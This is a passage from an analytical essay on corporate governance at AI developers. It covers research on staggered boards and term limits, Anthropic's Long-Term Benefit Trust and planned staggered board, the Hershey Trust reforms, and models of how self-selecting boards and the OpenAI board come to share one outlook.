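The best-known example of the delay is the fight over Airgas, an American distributor of industrial gases. In February 2010, a larger company, Air Products, publicly offered $60 a share for it. Airgas's directors refused and kept their poison pill in place. The nine directors were elected in three groups of three, so Air Products had to win two elections to control the board.

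Air Products won the first election in September 2010, when its candidates took all three seats. Stockholders also passed Air Products' proposed bylaw moving the next annual meeting to January 2011. This would have cut the wait for the second election from about a year to four months.

Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw in October, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down in November. The Supreme Court read the charter as giving each director a term of about three years, so cutting eight months off a term amounted to removing the director. Airgas's charter required 67 per cent of all the votes for that, and the bylaw had received fewer than half.

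Air Products raised its offer to $70 in December and said it would go no higher. By then its three nominees had been on Airgas's board for a few months, and they agreed with the other directors that $70 was too low. They had duties to all of Airgas's stockholders, and a closer look at the company seems to have changed their minds. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery let Airgas keep its poison pill, and Air Products gave up, a year after its first public offer and with another election months away.

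The French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas in 2015 for $143 a share. Supporters of staggered boards often cite that price as vindication. But share prices in general had also risen substantially in the meantime, and one good outcome can't show that directors usually refuse the right offers.

### What researchers have found at ordinary companies

In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian examined hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. They counted a staggered board as "effective" only if stockholders could not get round it by removing directors, enlarging the board or ending the staggered terms. No hostile bidder in their data won control of an effective staggered board through elections.

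| What happened to the target | Without an effective staggered board | With one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| The first bidder bought it | 34% | 14% |
| Another company bought it | 32% | 25% |

The three also estimated that effective staggered boards cost the targets' stockholders about 8 to 10 per cent in returns over the nine months after the bid, because the higher prices some of them got did not make up for the deals that failed. This is strong evidence that staggering keeps buyers out, but we can infer less from it about the great majority of companies, which never received a hostile bid.

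*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), by Bebchuk and Alma Cohen, compared companies by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Companies with staggered boards had a lower Q. The difference was greater when the staggered board was set up in the charter rather than the bylaws. This fits the idea that staggered terms entrench directors, since stockholders can usually change the bylaws, but not the charter, without the directors' agreement.

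Weak companies may adopt staggered boards because they fear a takeover, in which case the low value would come before the staggered board. Bebchuk and Cohen offered some evidence against this explanation but called that evidence only suggestive.

Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe tracked companies from 1978 to 2011 to see how their value changed when they adopted or dropped staggered boards. An early version of their paper reported that value rose after companies adopted them and fell after companies dropped them. The published version, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017), reports a weaker result. It found no evidence that staggered boards reduced value, and a positive relationship between the two at companies that innovate a lot or depend on close relations with employees, customers and suppliers. They suggest that these people commit more readily to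 a company that can't suddenly change hands.

Companies still chose when to change their boards, so even this comparison could mislead. Massachusetts removed much of that choice in 1990, while the British group BTR was trying to buy Norton, a local manufacturer. The state passed a law imposing staggered boards on public companies incorporated there, though a company could opt out. Robert Daines, Shelley Xin Li and Charles Wang used the law as a natural experiment in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (2021). Tobin's Q, profitability, investment, research spending and the number of patents all rose at the affected companies. The gains came mainly at innovative companies.

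This is a better design than a simple comparison of companies, but it covers only one state in one period. Massachusetts had many young technology companies, which might have done unusually well in the 1990s with any kind of board.

The *Airgas* rulings provided another test, because two courts changed the strength of staggered boards within seven weeks. In *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (2013), Cohen and Wang concluded from the share price responses that investors thought staggered boards reduced value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov replied that the result was not statistically significant under some other reasonable methods, but Cohen and Wang disputed this.

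Two later papers help explain the disagreement. In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018), Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon found no significant average effect on company value, and suggested that the effect varies from company to company. In *The Life Cycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (2022), William Johnson, Jonathan Karpoff and Sangho Yi found that takeover defences, including staggered boards, were associated with higher value at young companies and lower value as those companies aged. They also found that companies seldom removed the defences once they had them.

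Staggered boards stop takeovers, and their average effect on company value is probably small. Large American companies have mostly abandoned them anyway under pressure from investors, according to a Reuters report on Anthropic's plan, carried by KSL.com.

### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic intends to move in the opposite direction, toward staggered terms, though perhaps not for decades. The change comes when the founders' Class F share disappears, which happens once Founder LLC has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days and another 450 days have passed. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the employees' Class E stock disappears at the same time. The board then divides into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to the Reuters report.

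The groups could therefore appear no sooner than 540 days after the fifth of the seven co-founders leaves. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) points out that the Class F share has no time limit, so the change has no deadline. The first confidential draft of the registration statement had no founders' share, and Anthropic added it in a later amendment.

If a company adopts the plan before listing, a later board won't have to ask public investors for it. Legal 500 cites Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose founders ended up in the Court of Chancery after they tried to add control seven years late.

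Staggering seems meant to keep investors from winning several board seats at once. Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary Class A stockholders will fill the three seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't. With annual elections, a coalition of investors could take all three at one meeting. If each staggered group of directors included one of those seats, the coalition would need three meetings.

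Even then the investors would hold only three of the seven seats. The trust's seats already keep a hostile buyer from electing a majority, so staggering adds much less protection than it would at an ordinary company. Staggering would help most if the trust left one of its own seats empty, as it did for more than four months in 2026, because three new directors could then block any proposal on the six-member board.

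Staggering would also let directors chosen by the founders stay in office after the founders' votes ended. Under Delaware's usual schedule, the first group's terms end at the first annual meeting after the change, the second group's a year later and the third group's a year after that. A director whom Founder LLC had elected could stay for nearly three years after the Class F share disappeared. Investors could not remove that director without cause before the term ended unless the charter allowed it. Anthropic's prospectus warns, according to UA.News, that the company's structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote directors out.

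### Could the trust still dismiss its own directors?

The plan's effect on the mission depends mostly on what happens to the directors the trust elects. The Reuters report does not specify whether the groups include them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust in 2023 as having authority to elect and remove these directors, and the cover of the Anthropic registration statement describes the same two powers without tying them to the founders' share. That suggests the trust can still remove its directors after the founders have gone. But the cover only summarises the charter, and the answer depends on the charter's exact wording.

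If the trust's directors stay outside the staggered groups, the trust can go on replacing them whenever it likes, because Delaware lets a charter set a separate term for directors whom one class of stock elects. If they join the groups, the trust can still remove them at any time as long as the charter preserves removal without cause. If the charter does not mention removal, Delaware's default would probably prevent the trust, like everyone else, from removing them without cause.

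The trust elects four of the seven directors, leaving aside the disputed report that one of them needs the nominating committee's consent. In that last case, suppose the trust has one seat in the first group, one in the second and two in the third. Suppose also that all seven directors have come to defer to management, and the trustees want a board that will change course.

The trustees can replace one director at the first annual meeting, another at the second, and two more at the third, which gives them a majority. This takes two to three years, compared with one to two for the outsider in the first example, who could compete for every seat. The trustees fill only four of the seven seats, so they need all four unless they can win over one of the other three directors.

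So staggered terms could obstruct the trust for longer than they obstruct a hostile buyer at an ordinary company. In two or three years an AI developer might release several generations of models, and the trustees could do little except argue. They might also leave office before they finished, because the 2023 rules give them one-year terms. A trustee would have to be re-elected twice to serve as long as a director does in one term.

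### Which findings carry over to a mission

Most research on staggered boards measures stockholders' gains and losses, which are a poor guide to whether directors are loyal to a mission. A director who delays a profitable but dangerous model may lower the share price by doing the job properly. Some results that are bad for stockholders can be good for the mission. Bebchuk and his colleagues counted it as a cost when takeover targets stayed independent and their stockholders missed a good price, but a mission body may want the company to refuse almost any offer.

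The research finding is also less clearly a benefit when the company develops AI. If staggered boards make innovative companies invest more and file more patents, an AI developer with one might build powerful systems faster. The trust exists to consider questions such as whether that serves humanity, which can't be answered from the Massachusetts data.

The delay does carry over to mission-controlled companies. The bidders in the 1996 to 2000 data had money, lawyers and a strong incentive, but none of them won control through board elections at a company with an effective staggered board. Part-time trustees with no stock would presumably find it even harder. The evidence from ageing companies is also a warning. Anthropic's board would become staggered after most of its founders had left, and Johnson and his colleagues found that such defences tend to do more harm than good at that stage.

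Directors may need protection even from a mission body. The trustees could fall under management's influence, or the trust's special stock could pass to a holder who doesn't care about the mission. If trustees could dismiss directors at will, a new majority of them might then replace the most independent directors in a single day. Directors with fixed terms would have a year or more to resist and alert the public.

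How much weight this deserves depends on whether the trustees or the directors are more likely to be captured. The directors seem the greater risk, because they spend far more time with the company's managers and, unlike the trustees, may own its stock. A charter could still guard a little against both. For example, it could let a simple majority of the trustees replace a director at the end of a term but require four of the five to dismiss one earlier. Airgas had a similar rule for its stockholders, who needed 67 per cent of the votes to remove a director early. Four of five trustees' votes are much easier to get than 67 per cent of a public company's, but early dismissal would be impossible whenever the trust had only three trustees, unless the threshold were a share of the trustees in office.

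Staggered terms also do not protect directors from the pressure that changed OpenAI's board in 2023. Nobody had the votes to remove the four directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, but three of them gave up their seats after employees threatened to leave the company. Longer terms would not have made the employees less willing to leave.

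## Should mission directors and trustees have term limits?

Staggered terms make directors slower to replace, whereas a term limit forces them out even if the electors want to keep them. BoardSource, an American organisation that advises nonprofit boards, defines a term as the length of service before a director needs re-election. According to its *Terms and Term Limits*, a director may be able to renew a term indefinitely, and a term limit restricts how many terms a person can serve in a row. Tenure is how long a director actually stays. A director with one-year terms and no limit might stay for thirty years, and one with a ten-year limit might leave after ten months.

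### Terms and tenure at OpenAI and Anthropic

The bylaws that OpenAI's nonprofit filed in 2017 set renewable one-year terms. Adam D'Angelo has been a director since April 2018, so any term limit the Foundation has did not make him leave after eight years. Sam Altman had served about ten and a half years over two periods by November 2026. But most of the other directors joined recently, and the average tenure of all eleven is about three years, even counting both of Altman's periods.

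The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. Term limits for them would therefore matter less than term limits for the Foundation's own directors, whom no outside elector can replace.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) serve one-year terms. Neither the company's 2023 announcement nor the article by Morley and colleagues mentions a limit on renewals. Any limit would probably be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October 2026, according to loops. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January 2026 when their terms ended, after at least two renewals. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, joined the same year they did and is still a trustee, so a limit probably did not force them out unless it exempts him. The five current trustees have served a little over a year on average.

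Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, but the report in The Standard does not mention a limit on the number of terms. Of the trust's directors still on the board in October 2025, Reed Hastings had served longest, having joined that May.

### How many nonprofits set limits

In BoardSource's latest survey, 95 per cent of nonprofit boards had terms and 54 per cent had term limits. The most common arrangement was two consecutive three-year terms.

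Limits used to look more common. BoardSource (2016) reported 71 per cent, and BoardSource's *Term Limits* (2019) reported 72 per cent from the 2017 survey. A fall from 72 to 54 per cent in a few years would be large, and some of it may come from differences in who answered. The investment adviser CAPTRUST's *Nonprofit Board Member Term Limits* reports that 66 per cent of the nonprofits in its 2025 survey had limits. Those nonprofits may be richer than average, because CAPTRUST surveyed endowments and foundations.

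The limits are often looser than they sound. CAPTRUST notes that many boards let former members return after a year away.

BoardSource recommends term limits but makes an exception for family foundations, which may have few qualified candidates. An AI company's mission body has a weaker case for an exception. Although it needs people who can judge the technology and have no stake in the company, it can recruit from anywhere. The LTBT's recent choices include an economist and an astrophysicist.

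### What long tenure does to company boards

In *Zombie Board*, the best-known study of directors' tenure, Huang and Hilary (2018) found that a listed company's value first rises and then falls as the average tenure of its board increases. They argued that directors become more useful as they learn about the company but also become entrenched, and that learning matters more on newer boards and entrenchment on older ones.

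An earlier version of the study covered 2,158 companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, from 1998 to 2010. Chief Executive's *Why 9 Years Is a Lucky Number for Board Director Tenure* gives the sample as 13,989 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year) and puts the best average tenure at about nine years.

Successful companies may keep their directors longer, so the study also looked at companies where an outside director had died suddenly. A sudden death changes a board's average tenure for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. For example, if a board of nine averages 12 years and loses a member who had served for 28, the average falls to 10. Share prices tended to rise on the news when a death moved the average towards the best level, and to fall when it moved the average away.

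This is a clever test, though share prices may also respond to the loss of a particular person's skill or influence. The main results also measure value to stockholders, as most research on staggered boards does, but some of the other findings are closer to a mission body's work. Huang's *Zombie Boards* reports the same curve for executives' pay and the replacement of chief executives, which test whether a board stands up to management. Nonprofits have no share price, so nobody could repeat the main test on them in the same form.

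The study gives little support to the limits that nonprofits usually choose. If a board replaces its members at an even rate and they all stay as long as the rules allow, its average tenure is about half the limit. A six-year limit produces an average of about three years, and a ten-year limit about five. An average of nine years would need a limit of about 18. If the curve applied to mission bodies, average tenure would be too short at both the OpenAI Foundation and the LTBT.

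A board's average tenure can hide one powerful veteran among newcomers. An individual term limit addresses that problem better because it forces out only the veteran.

### The Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust owned 30 per cent of the chocolate maker and controlled 81 per cent of its votes (DuVall, 2016, *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*). It had a customary ten-year limit for trustees, but its board did not enforce it. Joseph Senser and Robert Cavanaugh had been trustees since 2001 (Lincoln Daily News), so by 2016 they had served for about 15 years.

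Pennsylvania's attorney general was the only outside authority overseeing the trust. The office investigated the trust for spending excessively and letting trustees stay too long, and asked Senser, Cavanaugh and a third trustee, Velma Redmond, to step down (Fortune, 2016).

In July 2016 the trust agreed to reforms, which the attorney general's office filed with a county court. The reforms limited trustees to ten years, capped their pay at $110,000 and required Senser, Cavanaugh and James Nevels to leave by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). Nevels had joined in 2007, so he had to leave before reaching the new limit. Redmond was not one of the three. FOX43 (2016) reported that the limit may be extended for a particular director.

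The board was to grow from ten members to 13. Five of the ten had to resign and another had already left, so four trustees would remain and nine seats would be open. The trust was working with a recruitment firm, Heidrick & Struggles, to fill them, and had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice of new appointments (Fortune (2016)). It had until the end of 2017 to fill the seats.

So an outside official got rid of trustees whom their colleagues had let stay. A term limit binds a self-perpetuating board only if its members care about keeping it or someone else can enforce it. Custom had not been enough here, and a written rule might not have been either if the trustees could amend it by themselves, as OpenAI's directors could under the 2017 bylaws.

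The outside official may also have legal problems. Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* explains that Pennsylvania's attorney general, Kathleen Kane, was under indictment when her deputies negotiated the agreement, accused of leaking grand jury information and lying about it. Her law licence was suspended, and she later resigned after a conviction.

Hershey's nine openings also show why a limit needs to be phased in. A $23 billion attempt to buy the company had just failed, and the new trustees might have had to decide on another bid soon after they arrived. BoardSource advises staggering terms so that no more than half of them, and preferably a third, end at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation could have a milder version of this problem, because four of its eleven directors joined or rejoined between November 2023 and March 2024. Under a six-year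 limit, all four would have to leave within about four months of each other.

### Overseers who leave and managers who stay

A term limit ends a person's control without anyone having to accuse them of failure. BoardSource describes limits as a respectful way to remove unproductive members, and they are also useful against powerful ones. If a six-year limit had covered everyone on OpenAI's board, Altman would have left the board in December 2021, almost two years before his colleagues voted him out, though he could still have run the company. Boards that exempt the chief executive lose this benefit and make the chief executive stronger relative to the other directors, who still rotate.

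Directors near the end of their last permitted term are also freer to object, because they no longer need their colleagues' votes to keep the seat. For the same reason, the electors have less influence over a director who has stopped trying.

The strongest argument against limits is that they remove people who have learned which questions to ask. *5 reasons that healthy boards need term limits*, by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, concedes that a board can lose expertise, relationships and some of its most dedicated supporters. The loss is greater for mission bodies than for most boards because their members are part-time and depend on the company for information. A new trustee may need a year or two to learn which safety tests matter and which managers answer candidly. On a board with a six-year limit and even turnover, about a third of the members would have served for less than two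 years.

Managers have no such limit. They can wait for a troublesome director to leave, and then brief the successor themselves.

A limit of two three-year terms would have removed D'Angelo from OpenAI's board in April 2024, a month after three new directors joined. He was the last remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman, so the board would have lost its first-hand knowledge of that group's reasons. Someone who thinks D'Angelo has become too close to the company might still have welcomed his departure.

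A limit can also leave seats empty. OpenAI's directors failed to fill three vacancies in 2023, and the LTBT went long periods with only three trustees. Forcing more people out would have made both problems worse. A limit can fail to remove directors if they stay until someone succeeds them, as in OpenAI's 2017 bylaws. Unless the limit overrode that rule, a director who had reached it could remain for as long as the others failed to agree on a replacement.

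These costs are mostly a reason to make the limit long. Ten or twelve years would leave time to learn the job and still prevent anyone from holding a seat for decades. Such a limit is easiest to adopt before anyone is close to it, since directors who would have to leave can vote against it.

### Why one-year terms are different

The LTBT's one-year terms put more pressure on trustees than a term limit would, because lazy or unsuitable trustees can lose their seats within a year. This is useful in a group of five.

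The same vote can remove a dissenter, much as Debra Turner's fellow directors dropped her at the Conrad Prebys Foundation. When Bahl and Robinson left the LTBT, both spoke warmly of it in Anthropic's statement, and nothing suggests that anyone pushed them out. But if the trustees dropped a dissenter at the end of a term in future, outsiders could not easily tell, because the announcement would look the same whether or not the trustee wanted to go.

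How often a trustee needs colleagues' votes depends on the length of each term. Over six years of service, a trustee with one-year terms needs five renewals, one with three-year terms needs one, and one with a six-year term needs none. Governors of the US Federal Reserve cannot be reappointed after a full 14-year term, partly so that they don't need to please the politicians who choose them.

Longer terms would make it harder to drop a trustee who does little. Grant Thornton suggests that one year can be too short for a nonprofit director and more than three too long. Still, the trust may have to oppose the chief executive only once or twice, and protecting a trustee who is willing to do that seems worth the risk of keeping an idle one for a few years. The trust could reduce that risk by letting four of the five trustees dismiss someone early if they publish their reasons.

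### Who chooses the replacement

A term limit determines when a seat becomes free but doesn't change who chooses the next director. If the OpenAI Foundation adopted a six-year limit, the sitting directors would still elect every new one, and a departing director could vote on their successor unless the rules prevented it. Within six years, none of today's directors would remain, but they or people they had chosen would have elected every member.

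At Hershey, the attorney general's agreement opened nine of 13 seats at once, far more than an ordinary term limit would. The trust still chose the new trustees. The attorney general's office had 30 days to review each choice and could object, but it had no right to nominate candidates itself.

Term limits can increase the influence of the people a mission body oversees. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing a trustee, so faster turnover would mean more of these consultations.

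## How does a board that picks its own members come to hold one outlook?

The sitting members of a self-perpetuating board elect each successor, with or without term limits. If they prefer candidates who think as they do, ordinary turnover can replace the members who think differently, one at a time, until the board is uniform, even if nobody planned it.

### Seven directors, split five to two

On a hypothetical board of seven directors, five hold one view of how to pursue the mission and two hold another. Occasionally a director leaves, and each of the seven is equally likely to be the one. The remaining six elect a successor by majority vote, each voting for someone who shares their view.

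If a seven-member board is split five to two in outlook, and each director is equally likely to be the next to leave, the majority will tend to grow. When one of the five leaves, the other four outvote the two and elect a like-minded replacement, so the split stays at five to two. When one of the two leaves, the majority fills that seat too, and the split becomes six to one. The chance of this is two in seven at each departure, so it takes 7/2 = 3.5 departures on average. The last dissenter then has a one in seven chance of being the next to leave, which takes another 7 departures on average. The board therefore becomes unanimous after an average of 10.5 departures, even though no director has dismissed anyone or changed their mind.

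Seven directors left the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the eight years before the crisis of November 2023. At that rate, 10.5 departures would take about twelve years. Smaller bodies with faster turnover can change much sooner. On average, a lone dissenter among the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would last five departures, and the trust had five in its first three years.

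When a board is split four to three, either side can end up in control. If one of the three leaves, the four elect a like-minded successor and the split becomes five to two. If one of the four leaves, which is slightly more likely, the remaining directors tie three to three and may be unable to fill the seat. If it stays empty until another director leaves, the side that loses that director is outvoted three to two, and the other side fills both seats. Assuming all directors are equally likely to leave, the original minority has a two in seven chance of taking control this way. The tie can't arise if a departing director stays until the board elects a successor, as OpenAI's 2017 bylaws allowed, since that director can still vote.

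A higher threshold gives a minority some protection. Suppose a seven-member board is split five to two, and a successor needs five of the six remaining votes. If a majority director leaves, the majority has only four votes, so the two dissenters can block any candidate they dislike and hold out for a compromise. But if one of the dissenters leaves first, the five can fill the seat by themselves, and the last dissenter can never block anyone. Only a requirement of all six votes would protect a single dissenter, but it would also let that director block every appointment.

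### Talent and thin majorities

Real directors also care about a candidate's ability. *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which members value both talent and similarity to themselves. As in the illustration, a random member leaves in each period and the others elect a successor by majority vote. If members value similarity more than talent, the majority always chooses candidates like itself and the group moves towards complete uniformity.

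If directors value talent more than a shared outlook, a secure majority elects the better candidate from either side. A narrow majority may still turn down a better candidate from the other side if it could lose control as a result. For example, when a director leaves a board of eight, the remaining seven elect the replacement. If they are split four to three, electing a talented candidate from the smaller side would make the board four to four. If one of the original four then left, the other side would have the majority.

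Members who expect to stay longer have more reason to protect their majority in this way, because they will have control for longer. So do members who are unsure how loyal their allies are. It also matters whether members can judge talent better within their own circle, as AI safety researchers or bankers probably can. The paper is theoretical and contains no data on actual boards.

*Organizational Spirals and Spontaneous Affirmative Action* (Moisson and Tirole, 2020) describes an exception. An organisation will deliberately recruit from its minority if its current mix of members puts off good candidates and it can still fix the problem. So a board that cares about its reputation may avoid becoming uniform.

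### How a board can drift

A board's outlook can shift even when its members prefer people like themselves. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models a committee whose members each hold a position on a line of opinion and vote for whichever candidate is closer to them.

Suppose a trust has five trustees, at positions 1 to 5. The trustee at 1 comes up for re-election against a newcomer at 6. The trustees at 4 and 5 are closer to the newcomer, while those at 2 and 3 are closer to the incumbent. In this model, a newcomer needs only half of the other members' votes to win, so the trust now occupies positions 2 to 6. A newcomer at 7 can replace the trustee at 2 in the same way. After five such votes, all the original trustees are gone and the trust occupies positions 6 to 10. Nothing in the model stops it from moving further.

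If a newcomer needs one more vote, making three of the other four, the middle trustee in this example can never move past position 13. If a newcomer needs all four, no new trustee can ever be beyond 9.

These worst cases assume that someone hostile chooses both the trustee who faces re-election and the newcomer. The nearest real equivalent is control over the list of candidates. A company that suggests most of the names could shift a mission body's outlook a long way, even if members honestly vote for the candidates whose views seem closest to their own.

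A high voting threshold also has drawbacks. Alon and colleagues found that on a board of seven, one director can become impossible to replace if all six others must approve the replacement, but not if only five must. In a group that keeps growing, a unanimity rule admits only people near the two extremes, because members all prefer the same one of two candidates only when both are near the same end.

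### Who boards recruit, and what dissent does

Company boards recruit heavily from people they know. In *Director Appointments* (2022), Ye Cai, Tu Nguyen and Ralph Walkling compared new directors at American companies with the pool of people the companies might have chosen. They reported that 69 per cent of the new directors had professional ties to the existing board, while only 13 per cent of the pool did. They interpreted this mainly as an easy way to find people of known quality, which is plausible, but recruiting this way also keeps out people whom nobody on the board has met.

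In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied social ties between directors and chief executives, such as a shared university, military service or home region, at the hundred largest American companies from 1996 to 2005. They found that 87 per cent of boards were independent by the usual legal tests, but only 62 per cent were when social ties were also counted. Boards that were independent on both measures paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results. Companies with socially tied boards may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the ties caused the leniency. But it is worrying for a body like the LTBT, whose formal rules on independence concern money.

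Experiments give cleaner evidence about disagreement, though on smaller questions. For *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. Each person had only some of the facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate beforehand almost never found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate.

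The number of dissenters also matters. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students to judge the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room, on his instructions, had given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the wrong answer about 37 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. In the model, then, going from two dissenters to one could be worse than going from one to none, because a lone dissenter may already have stopped objecting.

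### Was there a faction at OpenAI?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its donors paid for much of the early work on the dangers of AI, and several of OpenAI's directors had links to the movement. Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Tasha McCauley was on the British board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations.

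After the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, critics blamed the board's ties to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI. An OpenAI spokesperson had told VentureBeat that month that the outside directors were not effective altruists and that their contact with the movement was mainly about AI safety.

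The directors gave a different reason for dismissing Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said they had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight. Stokel-Walker notes that the outside review attributed the events to a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary came from the new board, which had an interest in calming things down, but it largely matches what the old directors said.

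A faction also doesn't fully explain the vote, because Toner and McCauley cast only two of the four votes against Altman. Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who had no similar ties to the movement, cast the other two. Sutskever's testimony suggests that he grouped his colleagues by their relationship with Altman rather than by their philosophy.

The two directors' share of the board rose to a third in 2023 only because three seats were empty, not because they had recruited allies. Toner's replacement of Karnofsky fits the selection model better, since she came from the same organisation, but it didn't change the number of directors with such links.

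The links may still have mattered. Someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will be more alarmed by a chief executive withholding information, and will tolerate less of it before deciding that he must go. Directors who reacted this way would be acting on a shared view of the facts, which is a much weaker charge than acting on behalf of an outside movement.

The later OpenAI board has drawn the opposite complaint, that too many of its directors come from business. By September 2026, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors had made their careers mainly in business, finance or corporate law. The selection model is one possible explanation, since Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo elected the first of the newcomers. Another is OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because a board of business people may sincerely regard business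 experience as talent.

The business directors have also elected people unlike themselves, notably the AI safety researchers Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Delaware's limit on overlap between the two boards probably helped, because it created seats that a busy chief executive had less reason to want. The limit did not require the directors to elect anyone from AI safety, so they deserve some credit for choosing Christiano. Still, two specialists on a board of eleven are in much the same position as the two dissenters in the model.

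### Has Anthropic's trust gained breadth or lost its purpose?

When Anthropic's trust began in 2023, all five trustees were close to AI safety, effective altruism or the kind of evidence-based charity that effective altruists favour. Christiano and Jason Matheny were the two AI safety experts, and Zach Robinson was running the Centre for Effective Altruism by the time he left the trust in January 2026.

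Of the five, only Neil Buddy Shah is still on the trust. Richard Fontaine came from national security, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from law and Ben Bernanke from economics. Bernanke joined in July 2026, according to Kahn, and Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Chris Stubbs joined in October, bringing the trust to four members, with one seat still open.

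In 2025 three trustees from the charity world elected Fontaine, the head of a defence think tank, which the simplest version of the selection model would not have predicted. When the trust elected Stubbs, only one of the three people voting came from the founding group. This looks more like the drift that Alon and colleagues described, in which a series of modest changes eventually produces a different membership. The change could also be deliberate. Effective altruism's reputation had suffered after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its best-known donor, collapsed in 2022, and the trustees may have wanted members whom governments and investors would take seriously.

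In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman called it potentially "quite concerning" that both AI safety experts had left, that nobody like them had replaced them, and that the trust was choosing company directors from outside the field. More than two years later, Mowshowitz wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

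Anthropic's own descriptions of its trustees show a similar change. When Bernanke joined, the company listed their collective experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. But the cover of the registration statement it filed in October still puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, though none of the four trustees then in office had made a career in AI safety.

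Anthropic defends its choices by arguing that powerful AI will affect far more than technology. When Fontaine joined, it mentioned global health, international security and the working of democratic institutions. This argument is reasonable, and the newcomers already knew something about AI. Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models, and Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI. The trustees' main job is to choose and judge company directors, and a former head of the Federal Reserve may well be better at that than a machine-learning researcher.

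But breadth doesn't explain why the trust has no AI safety specialist. A trust of five could have one and still include an economist, a lawyer and a security expert. Without one, the trustees must rely on the company or outside advisers to tell them whether a model is safe enough. If managers are wrong, the trustees may share their mistake.

The newer trustees may also be rather alike. They come from different fields, but all have held senior posts in established institutions, and such people tend to be good at reaching agreement and perhaps slow to start a public fight. This is only an inference from their careers, and Bernanke made some very unpopular decisions during the financial crisis.

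### What the members need to agree on

A mission body needs some shared commitment. A charity that fights malaria should not elect directors who think malaria unimportant, and excluding them is not capture. The model of drift strengthens this defence, because trustees who each prefer a slightly different purpose could, over enough elections, move the organisation away from its original one. Moisson and Tirole also allow that a majority which protects its own position is not always harmful. A uniform commitment to the mission may therefore be what the founders wanted.

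But people who share a purpose can disagree about the facts. Toner and Sutskever both cared about OpenAI's mission but disagreed in 2023 about whether letting the company collapse would be consistent with it. Anthropic faces a larger question of this kind, because its strategy assumes that the world is safer if developers who worry about AI are among those building the most powerful models. Someone could be fully committed to the mission and still think that assumption is wrong. If all the trustees accept it, they are unlikely to notice evidence against it, for much the same reason that the agreeing groups in the hiring experiment missed the best candidate.

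Agreement about the company's leaders is more dangerous still, because a mission body exists partly to decide whether they deserve their jobs. According to Anthropic, Cuéllar said when he became a trustee in January that its leaders had shown "a genuine commitment" to thinking about AI's effects on society. Robinson said on leaving that they cared deeply about the company's mission. Both may well have been right, and people rarely criticise a company in its own press release. But Cuéllar was working for those leaders within about seven months. Trustees cannot hold Anthropic's stock, but they can evidently take senior jobs there. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper. Even so, a trustee who might want such a job has a reason not to quarrel with the people who could offer it.

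The trustees consult the company about new members, which makes this kind of agreement more likely. A candidate who admired the mission but doubted Dario Amodei would probably not have an easy conversation with him. Even without a rule against that candidate, the trustees could pass them over by preferring, among several excellent people, one the company also liked.

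## Would outside electors hold mission boards to account better?

Trustees who elect their own colleagues can pass over anyone who doubts the company's leaders. An outside elector might choose such a person, but it might also choose badly or fall under someone else's influence. Two internet nonprofits, the Wikimedia Foundation and ICANN, have let outsiders choose directors for years, with mixed results.

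### Wikimedia's elected trustees

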